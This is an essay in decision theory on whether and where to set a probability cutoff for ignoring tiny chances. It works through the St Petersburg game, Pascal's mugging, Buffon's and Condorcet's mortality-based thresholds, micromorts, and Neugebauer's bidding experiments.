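# Justifying a specific numerical cutoff for ignoring small probabilities

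## Why anyone wants a cutoff, and what it has to do

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. On the standard account, every possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability, so even a remote chance counts for something, and for a great deal when enough is at stake. Since the early eighteenth century, a minority of mathematicians and philosophers has held instead that a sufficiently improbable outcome should count for nothing, whatever its value. This view, called probability discounting, requires a cutoff, the probability below which a person treats an outcome as if it could not happen. Proposed cutoffs range from one in ten thousand to about one in two quadrillion, and some are lower still. The choice matters beyond puzzles about gambling, because a project to prevent human extinction may change the odds only very slightly, and whether that change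 counts at all can depend on the cutoff.

### Expected utility and two troublesome gambles

On the standard account a rational person maximizes expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, illustrates the sum with two charities:

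- Charity A saves one life for certain: 1 × 1 = 1 life.
- Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives.

An expected-utility maximizer who values each life equally gives to B, although B will probably save nobody. Many people accept that choice, but this kind of reasoning becomes harder to accept when the probability is much smaller and the prize much bigger.

The oldest example is the St Petersburg game, which goes back to 1713, when the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli put an early version of it to a French colleague, Pierre Rémond de Montmort. In the modern form, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If heads first comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars: $2 on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third. The expected winnings are

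(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

and the sum grows without limit. Somebody who maximizes expected dollars should therefore pay any finite price for a single round. Yet three players in four will walk away with $4 or less.

Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replied in 1728 that the millionth dollar matters less than the first, and Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a version of this reply ten years later. It works well enough when the prizes are dollars, but not when the game pays 2ⁿ units of utility (days of happy life, say). Philosophers now argue about this second version, in which the sum diverges again unless utility has a ceiling.

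The problem also arises without an infinite sum. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who offers Pascal a deal. (Eliezer Yudkowsky had already named the problem in a blog post.) If Pascal hands over his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, the mugger will use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands it over. If Pascal had been a thousand times more suspicious, the mugger could have promised a thousand times as many days.

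The philosopher Peter Baumann disputes that last step, in a reply that Kosonen (2022) mentions in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. He argues that the bigger the promise, the less likely the mugger is to keep it, and that Pascal's probability should fall faster than the payoff rises. If that is right, raising the offer never helps. This is a decent answer to the mugger, but it doesn't work for the St Petersburg game, where the coin fixes the probabilities and suspicion can't lower them.

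Both cases push towards fanaticism, the view that any certain good is worse than some tiny probability of a large enough good. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call nearly the same view recklessness. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, they show why an expected-utility maximizer with unbounded utilities must accept fanaticism. For any certain good worth x and any probability p above zero, some outcome is worth more than x/p, because utility has no upper limit. A probability p of that outcome has an expected utility greater than p × x/p, which is x, so the maximizer prefers it to the certain good. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* gives a numerical example. One charity will certainly save a thousand lives. Another would fund research on a mythical substance, with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The expected value of the research is a million times greater.

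One could escape both puzzles by putting a ceiling on utility. Kosonen objects that saving some very large number of lives for certain would then be better than saving any larger number with a probability just short of one. Someone who finds that harder to accept than ignoring tiny probabilities has a motive to look for a cutoff. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) concludes from both puzzles that people should discount very small probabilities to zero, regardless of the utilities. He argues that expected-utility maximizers will in some situations almost certainly end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason.

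### Bernoulli's proposal, and his difficulty with it

The idea of a cutoff is nearly as old as the St. Petersburg game. In February 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote to Montmort that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when they promise a great deal (*Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, translated by Richard Pulskamp, 2013). His uncle Jakob had already worked with moral certainty, a probability so high that a reasonable person acts as if the matter were certain, and with its opposite, moral impossibility. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer 2010) recounts that Jakob wanted magistrates to fix the threshold for moral certainty, at 99/100 or perhaps 999/1,000, so that no judge could adjust it to favour one side.

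Nicolaus had no magistrate to set the cutoff for him. Writing to Cramer in 1728, he conceded that anyone who wants to price the game this way must first say how small a probability has to be to count as null, and that this is "impossible to determine". He thought the limits had some latitude, and that there was no more reason to treat a probability of 1/100 as null than one of 1/99. Cramer agreed and thought this favoured his own solution, because he could judge for himself how much wealth would still give him pleasure, but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

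Bernoulli tried all the same. In the version he and Cramer discussed, the prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, so that each toss adds half a coin to the expectation. No person of good sense, both men agreed, would give 20 coins to play. Bernoulli supposed that such a person refuses because he regards winning 20 coins as morally impossible. The prizes above 20 are 32, 64, 128 and upwards, and their probabilities add up to 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/32. So this man treats a probability of 1/32 as null. Strike out every prize whose probability is 1/32 or less, and four prizes remain, worth half a coin each. The game is worth 2 coins. (In a letter of 1732 Bernoulli kept the 16-coin prize, whose probability is exactly 1/32, and got 2½.)

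The derivation does not work. A man who refuses to pay 20 coins shows that he values the game at less than 20, not that he thinks winning 20 is impossible. Each possible toss adds half a coin to the game's value, so the game is worth less than 20 coins at every cutoff above roughly one in 1.1 trillion. Bernoulli's single datum therefore fits a cutoff of one in a trillion as well as it fits 1/32, and he reached 1/32 by guessing at the man's reasons.

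### Naive discounting and the price of the game

A more exact rule makes it possible to check whether any other price would do better. Kosonen calls the simplest version naive discounting. Fix a cutoff t. For each option, discard every outcome whose probability is below t, then scale up the probabilities of the remaining outcomes so that they again sum to one. In the language of probability theory, this is conditioning on the supposition that some outcome of probability at least t occurs. In symbols, if option X gives outcome o the probability p(o) and that outcome has utility u(o), then

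EUₜ(X) = Σ p(o)u(o) ÷ Σ p(o), with both sums running only over outcomes for which p(o) ≥ t.

Option X is at least as good as option Y exactly when EUₜ(X) is at least as great as EUₜ(Y). This naive rule has serious defects, most of which come from applying the cutoff to each outcome separately. There are more careful rules, such as tail discounting, which ignores a slice of probability at each end of the range from worst outcome to best. But the naive rule is good enough for comparing figures in the St Petersburg game.

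In the game that pays 2ⁿ dollars, toss n meets the cutoff if 2⁻ⁿ ≥ t, or n ≤ log₂(1/t). Let N be the last toss that meets it. Each toss up to N adds one dollar, for a total of N dollars, and the rescaling divides that total by 1 − 2⁻ᴺ. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, toss 13 meets the cutoff (its probability is 1 in 8,192) and toss 14 does not (1 in 16,384). The game is therefore worth 13 ÷ (1 − 1/8,192) dollars, or $13 and a fraction of a cent.

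The same calculation works for any other cutoff. The table starts with 1 in 128. Neugebauer reports that the French mathematician d'Alembert thought this probability too small to justify risking a fair amount of money, however large the prize.

| Cutoff | Last toss that counts | Largest prize that counts | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 128 | 7 | $128 | about $7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | $8,192 | about $13 |
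| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | $524,288 | about $19 |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ (1 in 2 quadrillion) | 50 | about $1.1 quadrillion | about $50 |

Between the second row and the last, the cutoff shrinks by a factor of 200 billion, but the price less than quadruples because the value of the game grows only with the logarithm of 1/t. Halving the cutoff includes one more toss in the calculation, which adds one dollar to the value.

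A cutoff can also be inferred from what people would pay to play. The philosopher Ian Hacking judged that few people would pay even $25, a view that an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* treats as widely shared. Taken at face value, this favours a cutoff above about 1 in 34 million, since with a lower cutoff the game is worth $25 or more. That would count against 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, but it doesn't help in choosing between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Even the evidence against 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ is weak, because people may balk at $25 only because extra millions would do little for them or because they doubt that any bank could pay. Paying in utility removes those influences, but then it is hard to believe that anyone has a firm view on whether the game is worth 13 units or 50. An uncertainty of ten units in the game's value means an uncertainty of a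 factor of a thousand in the cutoff. So the game that prompted the idea of a cutoff gives a reason to want one but almost no help in choosing it.

In other cases the choice of cutoff makes a large difference. Beckstead and Thomas describe a devil who visits someone with one certain year left to live. He offers ten years with probability 0.999 instead, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each new offer multiplies the prize by ten and the probability by 0.999, so every trade looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades the person has a chance of less than 10⁻²¹ of living 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night. Naive discounting stops the trading at a point set by the cutoff. The last acceptable trade is number 9,205 with a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, and number 35,214 with a cutoff of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The next offer then counts for nothing, even though its prize is ten times as large and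 almost as likely, and any cutoff has this drawback. A cutoff also doesn't make anyone more cautious about probabilities above it, so even a person with the higher of these two cutoffs would trade a certain year of life for about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a longer life.

A cutoff also has to require people to ignore small probabilities, not just permit it. Nicholas J. J. Smith argues that decision theory cannot demand infinite precision, so in any decision there is some probability threshold below which a person may ignore an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who are merely permitted to ignore long shots can still choose to consider them, and so can pay a fortune for the St Petersburg game without being irrational. Smith's threshold can also differ from one decision to the next, so he doesn't have to justify a single number, unlike those who want one number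 to rule out paying the fortune in every case.

### Two tests for a proposed number

If the price of the game cannot settle the figure, what could? Two demands seem fair to make of any proposal.

One test is whether the cutoff excludes the gambles that seem absurd and keeps the precautions that seem sensible. Absurd gambles set a minimum. To rule out paying Bostrom's mugger, the cutoff has to be higher than one in 10 quadrillion. A cutoff of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ is five times that, which is a small margin because the odds are only Pascal's guess. He put the chance that the mugger had magic powers at all ten times higher, at one in a quadrillion, so if he had trusted a man with such powers to keep his word, that cutoff would not have stopped him from paying. Sensible precautions set a maximum. People fasten seatbelts and wear helmets against risks that are small on any one trip, and a cutoff that made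 this pointless would be too high. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that seatbelts and helmets involve no fanaticism, but rejects the inference that one-in-a-million odds of a very large payoff justify arbitrary sacrifices. The minimum may not lie below the maximum. If some gamble at one in a million is absurd and some precaution at one in two million is prudent, no cutoff can exclude the gamble and keep the precaution.

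The other test is that whatever fact justifies the number must be a reason to ignore a probability, not just a description of people ignoring one. Neugebauer's own experiments show why the distinction matters. He offered people versions of the St Petersburg game that differed in the longest run of tosses allowed, and asked how much they would pay to play. People bid the same amount for every version that allowed more than six tails in a row, from which he concludes that they neglected outcomes with a probability of 1 in 64 or less. Even if he is right about them, it does not follow that they were right to do it. As a general policy it would be terrible, because a person who followed it would decline a free and painless test for a curable but otherwise fatal disease that one patient in a hundred has.

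The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection to the naturalist Buffon, who in 1777 based his cutoff on a risk of death that healthy men disregard. To get from how men behave to a rule for rational choice, Buffon would also have to assume that people's everyday reactions to risk are always rational, which hardly anyone believes.

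## Buffon and Condorcet: the risk of dying today

Buffon saw that he needed an argument to get from how people behave to how they ought to reason, and he offered one. Georges-Louis Leclerc, comte de Buffon (1707–1788), is best known for a natural history in dozens of volumes, but he studied probability as a young man and learned of the St Petersburg game from Cramer in Geneva in 1730. He published his essays on "moral arithmetic" in 1777. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca 2010) translates them into English.

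### From a mortality table to 1 in 10,000

Buffon wanted a unit for measuring hopes and fears, and he looked for it in the thing people fear most. His argument runs like this:

1. People fear death more than anything else.
2. A healthy man of 56 nevertheless has no fear of dying within the next 24 hours.
3. According to the mortality tables, the odds are 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 will live more than a day. His chance of dying is therefore 1 in 10,190.
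4. If a chance of that size gives no reason to fear death, it gives even less reason to fear or hope for anything else.
5. So "any equal or smaller probability must be regarded as zero".

Buffon then rounded the figure to 1 in 10,000. He chose a man of 56 because reason is fully mature at that age and experience has its full force, so nobody can attribute the man's calm to youthful ignorance. Buffon applied the result to hopes as well as fears because he thought the two differ only as positive differs from negative.

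Buffon illustrates the rule with a lottery that has one prize and ten thousand blanks. He argues that a man who buys a single ticket should have no hope of winning, since he has no more reason to expect the prize than to expect to be dead by tomorrow. If the man buys a ticket every day, Buffon suggests betting him, at even odds, that he will die before he wins.

The joke undermines Buffon's position. The bet is roughly fair only because the small chances add up over many tickets. Someone who bought one every day for twenty years would have about a 52% chance of winning at least once. If each ticket's chance were zero, the man could never win, and Buffon could safely have offered him odds of a thousand to one.

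Buffon used the same number as a standard for belief. When a natural event with an unknown but constant cause has happened fourteen times in a row, he puts the odds of a fifteenth at 2¹⁴ to 1, or 16,384 to 1, because he thinks each repetition doubles them. These odds exceed 10,000 to 1, so he counts the fifteenth occurrence as morally certain. He excludes games of chance, where past results have no influence on future ones.

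### Daniel Bernoulli asks for a smaller number

Buffon sent his idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who replied from Basel on 19 March 1762. Bernoulli approved of the method but thought the principle pointed to 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. He argued that the tables include people who are already ill, and who are not free from fear. Someone who wakes up feeling well is much less likely to die that day than the average man of his age.

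In a footnote, Buffon conceded that the odds for a strong and healthy man might be "a little more than ten thousand" to one, but he saw hardly any need to go as high as a hundred thousand. He added that the difference changed none of his main conclusions.

A later estimate supports Bernoulli. Condorcet's *Élémens du calcul des probabilités*, published posthumously in 1805, put deaths from short, acute illnesses at about a tenth of the total. If only these deaths take people by surprise, the chance that a man of 56 who feels well in the morning will die within a day is about a tenth of 1 in 10,190, or 1 in 101,900, which is almost exactly Bernoulli's figure. This is only a rough check, because some people with long illnesses feel well until the last day, but it suggests that Buffon was wrong by a factor of about ten, judged by his own method.

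His claim that the factor made no difference is nearly true for the St Petersburg game, where dividing the cutoff by ten adds only three or four tosses. But the factor matters a great deal to someone facing a risk of 1 in 50,000, which is small enough to ignore by Buffon's cutoff but not by Bernoulli's.

### Condorcet compares two ages

In his 1785 essay on majority decisions, the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician who applied probability to voting and the courts, objected that Buffon's way of speaking confuses probability with certainty, which are different in kind. He compared this to confusing the asymptote of a curve, a line that the curve approaches without reaching, with a tangent drawn at a very distant point. Like Buffon, though, he wanted to know what risk a person can neglect in practice, and he consulted the mortality tables to find out.

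What he took from them was a difference between two risks. He put the chance of sudden death within a year at 1 in 580 for a man of 37 and 1 in 480 for a man of 47. Dividing each by 52 gives the chance for a single week, and subtracting one from the other gives

1/(52 × 480) − 1/(52 × 580) = 1/24,960 − 1/30,160 = 1/144,768.

Practically nobody, Condorcet assumed, distinguishes between these two risks. He therefore proposed the difference as a risk that a man would treat as equivalent to zero where his own life is concerned. (Some later accounts describe it as a difference in the chance of dying within 24 hours, but the 52 in the denominators shows that the interval is a week.)

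Using the difference between two men's risks removes the part they share. This helps because everyone runs some risk of dying this week, and a man may be calm about it simply because he has always lived with it. If the older man is no more anxious than the younger, the extra risk itself seems not to worry him. A difference is also closer to what most decisions involve, since a sea voyage adds to a traveller's existing risk of death and a medicine reduces a patient's.

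But people can have reason to care about a difference in risk that they don't notice. A man of 47 may worry no more about dying than he did at 37, and at 57 hardly more than at 47. If none of these ten-year increases in risk mattered, the total increase by age 90 wouldn't matter either, yet at 90 he would be foolish not to have his affairs in order. Nobody ever chooses between being 37 and being 47, but a man of 47 who could have the younger man's risk without giving anything up would surely take it, even if he had barely noticed the increase.

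The size of the difference also depends on which ages one compares. In the *Élémens*, Condorcet uses Antoine Deparcieux's tables, which record the deaths of people who had bought into a French annuity scheme. A person of 20 had about a 1 in 102 chance of dying within the year, and a person of 50 about 1 in 58. The difference is 1 in 134 for a year, which Condorcet divides by 52 to get 1 in 6,968. (He calls the result a monthly risk, but it is a weekly one.) He says that a healthy man of 50 is scarcely more afraid of dying in so short a time than a man of 20 is. He then does the same calculation for a man of 65 and gets 1 in 1,820.

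| Risk that people supposedly disregard | Proposed by | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Death within a day at 56 | Buffon | 1 in 10,190 |
| Death within a day, for a healthy man | Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 |
| Extra risk of sudden death in a week at 47, compared with 37 | Condorcet in 1785 | 1 in 144,768 |
| Extra risk of death in a week at 50, compared with 20 | Condorcet in the *Élémens* | 1 in 6,968 |
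| Extra risk of death in a week at 65, compared with 20 | Condorcet in the *Élémens* | 1 in 1,820 |
| Sudden death within a week at 20 | Condorcet in the *Élémens* | 1 in 53,040 |

The largest of these figures is about eighty times the smallest. Condorcet could accept that spread because he thought the risk one may properly neglect varies with the subject, and he considered new laws, disputes over property and death sentences separately. He considered a risk of 1 in 1,820 small enough to serve as a basis for some commercial ventures. For a death sentence, he looked for the largest risk that a man could run while believing himself in no danger at all, because an innocent defendant should be at least that safe. His 1 in 144,768 is a benchmark for danger to one's own life, and people who list it beside Buffon's number as a rival universal cutoff are using it in a way Condorcet did not.

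An old treatise for actuaries, *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, dismisses both men's fractions as arbitrary and suggests that each person find out what risk his own temperament allows him to disregard. This is a sensible way to get a feel for small probabilities. Someone told that an operation carries a risk of 1 in 50,000 learns more from a comparison with the risk of dying in an ordinary week than from the fraction alone. But a cutoff that depends on temperament is higher for the reckless than for the timid, and it gives neither of them a reason to think his own cutoff is right.

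### The same sums with today's death rates

A cutoff taken from a mortality table moves when mortality does. Buffon's daily figure corresponds to a chance of about 3.5% of dying within the year. In recent United States life tables the chance for a man of 56 is roughly 0.9%. Spreading that evenly over the year gives

0.009 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.000025, or about 1 in 41,000.

So Buffon's cutoff falls to about a quarter of its original value. With Bernoulli's correction for healthy men, again assuming that one death in ten comes without warning, it would be about 1 in 410,000.

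For men of 37 and 47 the yearly chances in recent American tables are roughly 0.25% and 0.45%. Condorcet's subtraction then gives

(0.0045 − 0.0025) ÷ 52 ≈ 0.000038, or 1 in 26,000.

This figure is higher than his, but it includes all deaths, while he counted only sudden ones. If one death in ten is sudden, the risk of sudden death is 1 in 260,000. If one in five is, the risk is 1 in 130,000, slightly above the number he started with. The definition of sudden death affects the result more than two centuries of medical progress do.

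Buffon's result is the more awkward of the two. It implies that a sensible person should have treated a 1 in 20,000 chance of a prize as impossible in 1777 but should take it into account today. It is hard to see why better treatment for heart disease should make a gamble worth considering when nothing about the gamble has changed.

Buffon could reply that he should have chosen an older man. Men in their mid-seventies now have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on a given day, and many of them don't fear it. If their lack of fear justifies a cutoff as well as a 56-year-old's does, the cutoff returns to 1 in 10,000. But the same argument could support a higher cutoff. An American man of 90 has roughly a one in six chance of dying within the year, or about 1 in 2,000 per day, and some men of 90 don't worry about dying tomorrow.

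Buffon could just as easily have chosen a different interval. A man of 56 in his tables who has no fear of dying today probably has no fear of dying this week either, and his chance of dying this week is about 1 in 1,456. His chance of dying in the next minute is about 1 in 14.7 million. Since Buffon tells people to ignore every probability up to the one that causes no fear, his cutoff should be the largest risk that leaves a sensible man calm. Instead, he picked an age and an interval at which fear is absent and used the resulting probability.

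### Calm people with reasons to act

Even if Buffon had found the right man and the right interval, we could still ask whether the man's calm shows that he may treat the risk as zero. Buffon raised a version of this question himself. In his example, a friend entrusts a man with a large sum of money, and the man writes a note recording it the same day. The man acts as if he might die overnight, and Buffon agrees that he has reason to. Buffon replies that people often do more for others than for themselves, and that the man writes the note out of honesty and to reassure the owner, not because he fears for his life.

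This may well describe the man's feelings correctly, but it doesn't defend the rule. If the probability of sudden death is zero for all practical purposes, the owner has no reason to worry about it either. Buffon could fairly say that a note has other uses, since people forget sums and quarrel over them, so writing one does not prove that anybody gave weight to a 1 in 10,000 chance.

Insurance is a clearer example. Suppose the death of a 56-year-old man would leave his family a million dollars short. On Buffon's odds, one day of life insurance for that amount has an expected payout of about $98. If someone offers it to him for a dollar, he should buy it, and he can do so without feeling any fear. Under Buffon's rule, he would ignore the chance of dying that day and turn the offer down.

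Buffon also considered the objection that hope and fear are only feelings, which may not track probability. He replied that he was measuring the reasons that ought to produce the feelings. A wise man, he says, judges what his fears and hopes are worth by the degree of probability alone. This is a better view of reasons, but it takes away his evidence for a cutoff. If probability determines whether a fear is justified, the fact that people don't fear a risk doesn't show that its probability is small enough to ignore.

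The best way to repair the argument is to treat the man of 56 as a competent judge, who is calm because he has considered a risk of 1 in 10,000 and decided it is too small to bother with. But most men of 56 have never looked up the figure. A man who is calm because he vaguely supposes that his chance of dying today is one in a million has not judged a risk of 1 in 10,000. His calm may also be habit, since he has already lived through more than 20,000 days. Buffon could replace him with an actuary who knows the figure and still doesn't worry. The actuary's calm couldn't be due to ignorance, but it could still be habit, and whether he should pay a dollar for the insurance would remain an open question.

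A simpler explanation is that neither of them worries because there is little they can do. A man who has already seen his doctor and given up smoking cannot do anything more today about the risk that remains, and dwelling on it would only upset him. In Buffon's defence, helplessness doesn't usually make people calm. Prisoners awaiting execution are helpless and terrified. So the smallness of the risk must be part of the explanation. But that supports only the conclusion that a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is too small to be worth brooding over when brooding achieves nothing, not that it is too small to be worth removing.

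To get around this difficulty, Condorcet thought it would be best to use risks that people run voluntarily and for the smallest of reasons, such as the risk of drowning on the packet boat from Calais to Dover in good weather, or of being lost on a well-equipped ship bound for America in a favourable season. Passengers can stay on shore, so helplessness doesn't explain why they are calm. Condorcet had no figures for shipwrecks, so he compared ages instead.

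Even with the figures, though, he would have needed to show that passengers ignore the risk, and boarding the boat does not show that. A passenger may give a small risk its proper small weight and still decide that the trip to Dover is worth it. A choice between two boats that leave at the same time, one of them more likely to sink by 1 in 20,000, would test whether he gives the risk any weight at all. If he treats a chance of that size as zero, he has no reason to prefer the safer boat. A defender of the cutoff might allow him to use ignored probabilities to break ties. But if the safer boat costs a penny more, there is no tie, and a passenger who ignores the risk must accept an extra 1 in 20,000 chance of drowning to save a penny.

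### A year of ignored days

A daily risk also comes back every morning. If the chance of dying is 1 in 10,000 each day, the chance of dying at some point in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁶⁵ ≈ 3.6%.

If a pill cost a penny, had no side effects and prevented any death that would otherwise happen that day, Buffon's rule would give the man no reason to take it, because the rule counts the benefit as zero but still counts the penny. The same reasoning would apply every day, so over a year he would save $3.65 and run a 3.6% risk of a death that the pills would have prevented.

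Buffon's best reply is that the man should consider the whole year. A year's supply of pills costs $3.65 and removes a risk of 3.6%, which is far above the cutoff, so he should buy it. Condorcet reasoned this way about merchants, writing that the risk that matters is the combined risk of all a merchant's ventures of the same kind, not the risk of a single venture. In his 1785 essay he also recorded an argument for abolishing capital punishment based on the same idea. However reliable each verdict is, a long enough series of verdicts will very probably condemn an innocent person to death. If the chance of a fatal mistake is 1 in 10,000 in each case, the chance of at least one in 10,000 independent cases is about 63%.

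This reply handles the case of the man with the pills, but it defeats most of Buffon's purpose. Buffon wanted a rule that told a man what to ignore on a given day, and now the man has to know how many similar days are coming before he can apply it. The reply also means that the rule no longer dismisses the daily lottery ticket. Over twenty years its buyer has a 52% chance of winning the prize, so if he considers those years together, he can't treat his hope of winning as zero.

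### Stakes larger than one death

Buffon extended his argument from the fear of death to every other hope and fear by assuming that nothing matters more to a man than his own death. If a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying should leave him unmoved, then so should the same chance of losing his money or winning a lottery. The step is reasonable for stakes of that size.

Buffon's argument gives no guidance when more is at stake than one man's life. Even if an engineer is untroubled by a 1 in 10,000 chance that he will die today, it doesn't follow that he may ignore the same chance that his dam will burst today and drown a town of 50,000 people, where the expected number of deaths is five. Buffon can't simply reply that a negligible probability is negligible whatever it is a probability of, because that is the conclusion he set out to prove, and a man's calm about his own death is no evidence for it.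 The gambles that make people want a cutoff, such as Barrett's research project with its 10²⁷ happy lives, all involve stakes far above a single life.

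## One in a million: what people ignore and what they guard against

Buffon relied on one kind of behavior, a man's calm about his own death. But people also insure against small risks, bid on them in experiments and pay engineers to reduce them. One in a million is the figure that comes up most often in discussions of this wider evidence. The French mathematician Émile Borel also chose it as the cutoff for decisions by a single person. Some regulators use a similar figure, treating an added risk of death of about one in a million (per year for some, per lifetime for others) as too small to require action.

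### A unit for small risks

Ronald Howard, who taught decision analysis at Stanford, gave a one-in-a-million chance of death a name, the micromort. Some recent figures:

- **Driving in the United States:** the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023, which is one micromort every 79 miles. (The count includes pedestrians and passengers, so the driver's own share is smaller.)
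- **Skydiving:** the United States Parachute Association recorded 10 deaths in about 3.65 million jumps in 2023, or 2.7 micromorts per jump.
- **General anaesthesia:** Britain's Royal College of Anaesthetists puts the risk of death at about 1 in 100,000, or 10 micromorts.
- **Being a 56-year-old American man for a day:** about 24 micromorts, at today's daily risk of 1 in 41,000.

Few people would notice a change of one micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, but the US Department of Transportation assigns it a dollar value. In 2023 the department valued each expected death that a safety rule prevents at $13.2 million, or $13.20 per micromort. A rule that spares 100 million drivers one micromort each will save about 100 lives, so the department can be almost sure of saving somebody. Its valuation therefore doesn't show that an individual driver should care about one micromort.

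### Precautions against remote dangers

Gregory Lewis (2022) makes a better argument about individuals in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. Lewis, who works on reducing the risk of existential catastrophe, was answering people who thought that working on a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 meant falling for a version of Pascal's wager. A Pascalian probability here is one so small that acting on it resembles paying Pascal's mugger. Lewis thinks 10⁻¹⁰ could reasonably count as Pascalian and 10⁻² definitely doesn't. He draws a line, which he calls very conservative, at one in a million. Nothing at or above it is Pascalian, he argues, because people routinely act on risks of that size and others call them prudent. He doesn't claim that everything below the line is Pascalian, but allows that 10⁻⁶⁰ may need different treatment. So he is proposing one in a million as a maximum for the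 cutoff, which could be far lower.

Lewis's first example is engine failure on airliners. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and Lewis takes one in a million flights as a comfortable upper bound on the chance that such a failure causes a fatal crash. Yet designers make sure that an airliner can fly on its remaining engine, and pilots rehearse the failure in simulators and brief for it before each take-off. Skipping one briefing would add much less than one in a million to the chance of a crash, but nobody thinks that pilots who do the briefing are falling for Pascal's mugging.

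The problem with this example is that an airline sets one procedure for hundreds of thousands of flights, rather than having pilots decide flight by flight. Over all those flights, the chance of a crash is well above one in a million.

Voting is harder to treat this way, since each voter decides for himself. Lewis cites an estimate that the chance of casting the decisive vote is k/N, where N is the number of voters and k lies between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election is. With 50 million voters and k = 5, the chance is 1 in 10 million. Suppose the better government would be worth $1,000 to each of 50 million people, or $50 billion. The voter's own expected gain is a hundredth of a cent, but the expected gain to everyone is $5,000, which seems worth half an hour of the voter's time. A person with a cutoff of one in a million has to treat that $5,000 as zero. Many people vote out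 of duty or habit, so high turnout doesn't show that they are acting on the small chance. Lewis must also claim that acting on it would be sensible, and a defender of the cutoff can deny that.

Lewis's third example is the search for asteroids that could hit the Earth. He puts the chance of a "planet killer" at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and thinks most people are glad that somebody is looking. There is only one Earth and the figure already covers a century, so the decision can't be recast as one about a much larger risk spread over many cases. But the search also covered smaller asteroids. NASA's first big survey, in 1998, aimed to find those more than a kilometre across, which hit roughly once in 500,000 years, or 1 in 5,000 per century. That risk is reason enough to pay for telescopes even with a cutoff of one in a million.

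So none of the three examples settles what motivates people. Lewis has a good reply to the separate worry that the precautions may be excessive. He says that airlines may spend too much on safety, but if so, the problem is that the costs exceed the expected benefits, which can be shown by calculating both. People who want to relax a safety rule do seem to argue this way, in terms of dollars per life saved. They would persuade few people by saying that a one-in-a-million risk should be treated as zero.

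Lewis's evidence also avoids one weakness of Buffon's, because the engineers who design for engine failure know the failure rate and have argued about it for decades.

A commenter on Lewis's post argued that the size of a probability matters less than its basis. If a well-tested model of asteroid orbits gave a programme a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, we should take the figure at face value. We should be suspicious of a figure that someone has more or less made up, because it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis shared this suspicion but would respond by lowering the estimate and then acting on it as usual. Either approach deals with the mugger without a cutoff, but neither helps with the St Petersburg game, and Baumann's reply doesn't either.

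### Bids that stop rising

Neugebauer used his shortened versions of the St Petersburg game to test how improbable a prize must be before people ignore it. The games pay €1 if the first toss ends the game, €2 if the second does, €4 if the third does and so on, up to a maximum prize that differs between groups. The amount people offer to play should keep rising with the maximum if they weigh every prize, but should level off at some point if they ignore improbable ones.

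In the first experiment, 137 economics students in Hannover bid their own money in an auction for the right to play. Winnings were capped at €250, €1,000 or €10,000 for three groups and uncapped for the fourth. Median bids ranged from €1.50 to €2.01, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. To look for a plateau at lower caps, interviewers then asked 361 people in a university restaurant, most of them students, the most they would pay to play. The expected winnings in this table follow from the rules of the game.

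| Maximum prize | Chance of winning it | Expected winnings | Median offer | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 1 in 16 | €2.63 | €1 | €1.39 |
| €16 | 1 in 16 | €3.00 | €2 | €2.58 |
| €32 | 1 in 32 | €3.50 | €3 | €3.56 |
| €50 | 1 in 64 | €3.78 | €3 | €3.17 |
| €100 | 1 in 128 | €4.28 | €3 | €4.82 |
| €1,000 | 1 in 1,024 | €5.98 | €3 | €5.91 |

A third experiment, with 232 students in Granada, gave a similar result. The median bid was €1.10 with a €16 maximum and €1.58 with a €32 maximum, and raising the maximum further made no significant difference. Neugebauer therefore concludes that 1 in 32 is the smallest chance to which people give any weight.

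The median offers do level off, but the average offers follow the expected winnings fairly closely all the way to €1,000. This is partly due to a few very high offers, which are doubtful because the people who said they would pay €50 or €100 refused to play when the interviewers offered them the game for €5. Other offers are doubtful too, since only 19 of the 99 people who named €5 or more agreed to play at that price.

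The comparisons between groups were also rather weak. Neugebauer calculates that each test of two groups above the plateau had less than a 50% chance of detecting a small difference. He gets a much higher figure by combining the tests as if they were independent, although several use the same group of people.

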